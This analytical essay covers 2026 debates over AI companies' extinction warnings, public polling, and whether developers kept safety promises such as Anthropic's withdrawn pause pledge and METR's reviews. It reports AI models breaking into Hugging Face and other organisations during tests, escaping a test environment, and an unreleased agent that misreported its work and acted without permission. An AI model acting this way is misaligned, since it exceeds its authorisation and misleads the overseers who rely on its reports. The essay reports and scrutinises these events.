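Some people who shared the concern thought this success had come too early. They worried that if dangerous AI was still more than a decade away, the public would spend years enjoying the benefits and tolerating ordinary harms. By about 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, just as the real danger was approaching and support for precautions mattered most. They advised colleagues to say openly that nobody knew the timing, and to work with people who cared about bias and other present harms. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would dismiss the whole subject. So far the reply has held up better. Models improved faster than most people expected,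 and large majorities still told pollsters in 2026 that AI worried them. A backlash could still come if several more years pass without a catastrophe.

### Mythos Preview and the incidents of July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to fix their own first. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had been a vaguer claim about what strangers might do with it, whereas Anthropic described an ability that outsiders could test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to take over the institute's small simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This shows that Anthropic had not invented the ability to make its product sound powerful, but not that the model could break into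 a well-guarded company, because the test network was weakly defended and nobody was responding to the attack.

The restriction still had commercial uses. It made the model look exclusive, and about two months later Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. But Anthropic also gave up sales in the meantime, whereas OpenAI gave up almost none in 2019, when it had no such product to sell.

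In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, working together during a test, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident". Within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

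Some observers pointed out that in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, people had switched off some of the models' guardrails, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models can do than of how they behave in ordinary use. The incidents also showed that the companies could not reliably contain their own experiments, which is a competence problem whatever the models were like. An incident with a named victim is much harder to exaggerate than a forecast, because the victim can contradict the story.

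### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Coxon accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

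Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. Altman agreed that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but said this did not mean stopping. Amodei's warning is more specific than most because he named an event and a period ending in September 2027. But he said "might" and made the warning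 conditional on what companies do, so if nothing like this happens by then, it would count only mildly against him.

### The case that danger sells

Critics make three separate accusations, and each has something to it.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe they own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He does not say that the fear is fake, but he thinks the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not".

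The accusation that these warnings are a distraction comes partly from former employees. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems used to kill people. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) carried her remarks and also listed data centres, surveillance and hacking incidents among the subjects companies might be glad to avoid. Shoker knows OpenAI from the inside and has less to gain from its share price than its executives do.

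Critics also say that warnings invite rules that favour incumbents. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may let only a few large companies build it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, argued that frightening talk supports the idea that only a few firms can build AI safely. It noted that Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. Even a voluntary slowdown could benefit the leading companies if it also held back their competitors.

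The September timing fits these accusations fairly well, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and American elections were two months away. It also fits the view that the warnings were sincere, because models had broken into other companies' computers in July and an employee had just publicly resigned.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls all three stories clearly false and gives three reasons.

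His first point is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Grace and colleagues. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have campaigned about the danger since 2023. They shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

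This is good evidence, though less clear-cut than Alexander suggests. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. The survey answers also vary. In the 2023 edition, as Kestin and Soares note, a question with the same description of the outcome got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Nor do all experts rank extinction first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance over a longer period and still worry more about cyberattacks before 2030. Unaffiliated experts therefore support the claim that the danger is serious more than they support treating it as the main subject.

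Alexander's second reason is that company leaders said the same things before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

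The 2013 discussion is strong evidence that Amodei's fear is real, since he had nothing to sell at the time. The internal presentation is nearly as strong, because such presentations aren't meant to impress the public. We can't learn much from either about why he chose a particular week in 2026 to repeat the warning, or how he chose his words. Hedley's account also suggests that executives in the same company can have quite different motives.

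His third reason is that such a plot would be very stupid, and much of the evidence supports this. Axios reported a poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives privately told it that they feared a movement to ban the technology. A company that wanted friendly regulation could presumably ask for it without telling voters that its product might kill them. But this is the weakest of the three arguments, because a message that frightens customers can still attract investors, and companies sometimes adopt foolish plans.

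Alexander and Serazio are partly addressing different questions. Alexander shows that the leaders probably mean what they say, while Serazio claims that the warnings help sales whether or not the leaders mean them. But Serazio doesn't measure the warnings' effect on sales. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies apparently prefer to talk about convenience when they pay to reach consumers, so if warnings of doom are a sales pitch at all, they are probably aimed at investors.

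### What would separate the two readings

A warning can be sincere and also benefit the person who gives it, so the benefit alone is weak evidence that they don't believe it. How strongly the warning indicates belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the speaker would be to give it if they believed it with how likely they would be if they didn't.

A hypothetical listener is undecided about whether an executive really fears AI. She thinks he would warn the public 90% of the time if he did, and 45% of the time if he didn't, because warnings bring in investors. His warning is twice as likely if he is sincere, so it should raise her belief in his sincerity from 50% to 67%. Then she learns that he said the same thing years before he had a company. If she thinks 30% of sincere executives would have such a record and only 3% of insincere ones, the record is ten times as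 likely if he is sincere, and her belief should rise to about 95%.

Costly acts are useful for the same reason. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares, and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Few people would do that for a belief they didn't hold. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. That would also be costly, but outsiders can't easily see how long a pause lasts or what it delays. Evidence that warnings were insincere would include internal messages showing that a company planned them around a sale of shares, or a company lobbying for rules its small rivals couldn't meet and against rules that would bind itself.

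However, even a listener who is certain that an executive is sincere should not become much more confident that AI is dangerous. People who found AI companies tend to be those who already believe that AI will be enormously powerful. Suppose 80% of such founders would sincerely fear extinction if the danger were real, and 60% would if it were not. A listener who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should then raise that estimate only to about 13%. Much of the debate is about motives, but settling that question can only remove a reason for dismissing the warnings. It can't do much to establish that they are right. Tests by outsiders and incidents like the one at Hugging Face provide more direct evidence about the danger.

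### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Political scientists have tested the charge that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. All then reported how much various dangers worried them.

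The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In every experimental condition, people worried more about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe.

These experiments are large and make the right comparison. Their results make the simplest version of the charge hard to defend, because people don't seem to have a fixed supply of worry about AI that fear of extinction uses up. But the participants had just read a few headlines, which is unlike following months of coverage. Shoker was also talking about what companies and the press choose to discuss. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, and an experiment on readers can't show what editors and lawmakers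 neglect as a result.

The Harvard event described by Kestin and Soares is a smaller example of a warning that raised concern. Soares, who leads an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions, including counterarguments from Kestin. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

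The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree. The difference between newcomers and experts is still interesting because public warnings are meant to reach newcomers.

### Executives persuade less than events

The research firm Engagious found a different result while looking for messages that would win support for AI safety rules. It held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

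In July, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the effect sizable and writes that people stopped regarding the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

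If the result is right, a failure in one of the companies' own laboratories persuaded almost everyone, but half the audience gave little weight to their leaders' opinions. This is awkward for the companies, but it is also roughly how a careful listener should respond. She would expect executives to say such things, but would not have expected the incident unless models were already capable of it.

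But these focus groups are weak evidence. They were small, and Engagious doesn't give their sizes. It didn't assign people to the scripts at random, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade. The new script also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. News about AI between July and August could also have affected the results. A proper test would randomly give some people the executives' warnings and others the incident, with everything else the same.

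Other findings from the same groups suggest that belief in catastrophe may matter less to policy than campaigners suppose. In July, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but accepted particular rules. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about health, food and economic growth. Participants didn't believe many of its claims, so they were discounting hype about AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

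### Concern and trust in the polls of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the clearest before-and-after figures, from two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. The first ended in March, before the release of Mythos Preview, and the second ran from mid-June to mid-July, mostly before news of the Hugging Face incident. Over 90% of the second group had also answered the first survey.

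| Opinion | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has not regulated AI enough | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Anthropic's warning in April therefore had no visible effect on people's general expectations. The survey could detect a real change, as the figures for data centres show, but data centres are buildings that might go up near people's homes.

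In a poll of 3,008 voters in late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high. These voters may have felt that they could do nothing about the risk, or they may not have meant much by "likely".

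After the September warnings, about two-thirds of Americans told Politico's pollsters that there was at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, and 17% were almost certain of it (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The two-thirds figure is not directly comparable with the 27% in June, because "at least a moderate chance" is much easier to agree with than "likely". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people and wanted development slowed but not stopped. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

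Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while only 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March, although Coxon, Amodei and Altman had all given their warnings in between.

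Trust in the companies was already low. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported that in an August survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, more than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Altman. So Amodei, the executive best known for warnings, was if anything slightly less trusted than his rival. In September, Quinnipiac asked adults of all ages about AI company leaders in general, and 74% had little or no trust in them. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that nearly three in four people in another September poll thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. The September warnings can't have caused most of this distrust, since it was already so high in August, but they don't seem to have ended it.

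Amodei wrote in August that people think badly of AI because the industry has not delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because executives talk about risks. If he is right, the distrust comes from disappointment with hype. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, suspects that the talk about safety is itself the problem, because a company that keeps mentioning safety reminds people that there is something to fear. She points to airlines, which by the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance in their advertisements in case these made people think of crashes.

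Neither side can point to data that would settle the question. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to more than half. Most of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, when people were first trying ChatGPT, reading about lost jobs and hearing about both open letters.

Experimental evidence supports part of Gioino's argument. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 participants saw some form of notice about the risks of using chatbots for health information, and 116 did not. Those who saw a notice rated their trust in chatbots at an average of 2.73 out of 5, against 3.13 for the others, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. They also thought chatbots were less competent and honest, and were less willing to follow chatbots' advice. But a notice about mistakes suggests that the product is unreliable, whereas a warning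 about extinction suggests that it is powerful, so the two might affect trust differently. Lower trust is also the right result if people had trusted chatbots too much with their health.

University scientists may be better placed to give warnings than executives. In a 2013 British survey about biobanks, about twice as many people had high trust in university scientists as in industry scientists. Nobody has shown that this advantage carries over to AI, where many prominent academics have worked for AI companies.

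People can share AI leaders' fears without trusting them. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought the leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, so 74% either rejected that explanation or weren't sure. If 74% also distrust the leaders, as Quinnipiac found, then at least 48% distrust them without thinking the warnings are a marketing stunt, assuming the two polls describe the same population. That position is reasonable, since someone who doesn't trust a company to handle a dangerous product may still believe its warning about the product.

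## Developers' safety promises since 2023 and how far they were kept

An executive can sincerely fear AI and still run a company that breaks its safety promises. These promises should be easier to judge than forecasts because they concern the company's own conduct, but since 2023 developers have seldom published enough to show whether they kept them. Several have also rewritten promises before anyone could test them.

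### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test new models for dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

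*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

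A zero meant that the researchers had found no company document showing compliance, so a company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Developers have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and some of the companies scored on weight security hardly build models. A high score is ambiguous too, since a company may have been doing these things before it promised to. The study therefore measured how well companies documented their compliance, which still matters because outsiders have no grounds to trust a promise if they can't see that it was kept.

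OpenAI made a more expensive promise the same month. It set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was a looser commitment than it sounded, because a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it had a year or two later, and the company could have waited until 2027 to provide most of it. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received.

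Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below that level. This was the strongest promise that so many developers had made together, but each company could set the level itself.

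By late 2025 only 12 companies had published frameworks, so at least four signatories had missed the deadline by months. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. These scores measure the quality of the written promises, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured how well companies documented keeping theirs. Neither group of researchers could see what went on inside the companies.

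### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The usual design is a chain of if-then commitments:

1. The developer chooses a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and describes what a model would have to be able to do to contribute to it. This is the threshold.
2. It tests its models for that ability as they improve.
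3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft.
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, it waits until they are.

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. According to the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

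People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on a framework like this, because someone who considers the warnings hype gives up nothing by accepting a rule for a threshold she expects no model to reach. The developer also makes its decision before it has a finished model that customers want to buy.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds for stricter safeguards had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, and it activated its third level of safeguards for some models in May 2025.

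A developer also has a reason not to find that it has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, relays Anthropic's own argument that its old policy created this incentive, because reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer implies that the company will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some more demanding ones, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry.

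Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that the ambiguous thresholds made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone: the research institute RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

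In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining its decisions. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade its own progress on them, though it said the goals were not hard commitments. If a competitor adopted a better safeguard, Anthropic said it would make a significant effort to match it as long as the cost was similar.

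Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have attracted enormous attention and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

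They were still fairly positive about the new policy. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest admission to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The old promise was also weaker than most people believed. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers overlooked this clause, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

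A pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the developer's business, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that point approached. Withdrawing a pledge before it applies is not quite the same as breaking it, but anyone who had trusted the company because of the pledge, for example by going to work there, had relied on a commitment that was gone when it might have mattered.

Anthropic lists three more versions of its policy by the end of May, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may well be improvements, since nobody wrote good rules for this at the first attempt. But after four changes in about three months, the current version is a poor guide to what the company will do next year.

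### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google

By the spring of 2025, the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had all made their precautions depend in some way on what their rivals did. In February 2025 Google revised its framework to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the decision.

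In its White House commitments, Google promised to publish a safety report for every significant new model, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. It published a short report about three weeks later and said the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied. Both positions were defensible because neither set of commitments defined an experimental release. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, which would have prevented this dispute.

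### What outsiders found behind the assurances

Anthropic's Risk Reports fulfil a promise and also contain assurances, and METR has reviewed parts of both reports published so far. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

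The next report, in August, was 186 pages long and contained several admissions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. It had cited these classifiers as a success of its policy, so for most of a year it had kept its best-known promise less well than it believed. No outside audit found the gap, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says this one persuaded him that they were valuable.

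Anthropic was less forthcoming in the August report about the speed of AI research. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because version 3.0 of the company's policy had set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

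The public sentence was probably true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public summary of the Reactor Safety Study's results was likewise more reassuring than the underlying analysis.

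METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company may have been about to announce this anyway. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The older policy had a lower threshold (a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher), and crossing it required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

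OpenAI's assurances were challenged from inside the company and in the courts. By early October, weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI and called its culture "broken". He had led the writing of its safety reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson knew better than almost anyone how the published reports compared with the internal evidence, so his departure should lower readers' confidence in them somewhat. But his criticism was about the company's culture, so readers can't tell from it which statements in the reports to doubt.

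On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. These might show what OpenAI's staff believed when it made these assurances, and might do so sooner than the Atomic Energy Commission's files, which the public waited decades to see.

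These complaints concern a product already on the market, but companies never release some of their most capable models. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies may not have been through much safety testing, and that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports Chan's argument that published tests may not reflect how developers use a model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with their safeguards switched off, the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Even an honest test of the public version would have revealed little about that danger.

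In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster. This criticism of the company as a whole doesn't contradict METR's finding that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, because a company can have fairly safe models today and still be on a dangerous course.

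Signing takes very little effort, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's safety. It is better evidence that developers face consequences for breaking or withdrawing a promise. The statement appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its signatories used the company's earlier commitment against it. Developers that had never promised to pause did not face that accusation.

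### Why a costly act is more informative

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was used internally or by customers, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

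Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer puts safety ahead of its release dates. Nearly every developer promises to, so she expects to hear the promise from 95% of developers that mean it and 85% of those that don't. Hearing it should raise her estimate from 50% to only 53%. Cancelling a finished model is much rarer. If 30% of developers that mean the promise would cancel one in a given year, and 5% of those that don't, a cancellation should raise her estimate from 50% to 86%.

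However, the second figure depends on cancelling an agent being expensive for a careless company. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a careless company might cancel it to avoid angering customers. If 15% of careless companies would do that, her belief should rise only to 67%. OpenAI also already had a good model on sale and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay must have cost it something while it was preparing to sell shares, but probably not much.

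The cancellation is more convincing alongside OpenAI's other safety measures. In early August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra could carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and delayed the model for further testing, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees may use it, according to its safety overview. In September it disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.

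OpenAI still decided for itself when it had done enough. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyberattacks, and limited its most powerful abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Outsiders could at least check the rating, and in December the UK's AI Security Institute reported evidence that supported it, as the model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network.

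A statement that demands little of a developer can also be informative if outsiders can check it. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months demands much less than a pause would, but anyone can see whether a report appears. The second came out within six months of the first. A developer could promise a pause fairly safely without ever intending one if the threshold was vague, but it would be foolish to promise a publishing schedule if it intended to stop publishing.

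### What redaction takes away

Anthropic also let METR look at its internal records, which would have been risky if it had only wanted a favourable quotation. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse particular requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it used that freedom to criticise Anthropic's public report.

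Terms like these determine what a favourable review means. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report under an earlier agreement. They saw only the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it, though it did neither. But if a company can suppress bad reviews, the published ones are likely to be more favourable than average. Readers can't tell how many reviews a company has suppressed unless somebody is free to disclose it.

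In the eleven-week assessment, Anthropic could black out confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered. METR could share its broadest conclusions but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since Anthropic and its critics both worry about a race, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead.

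The material that remains public is mostly an analysis of benchmark scores. After October 2025, the scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of calculating this gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An outsider with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had hardly changed or had nearly tripled. METR was more confident that the rate had about doubled because it had seen more evidence, but readers have to take its word for that. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its word "much more than would be ideal".

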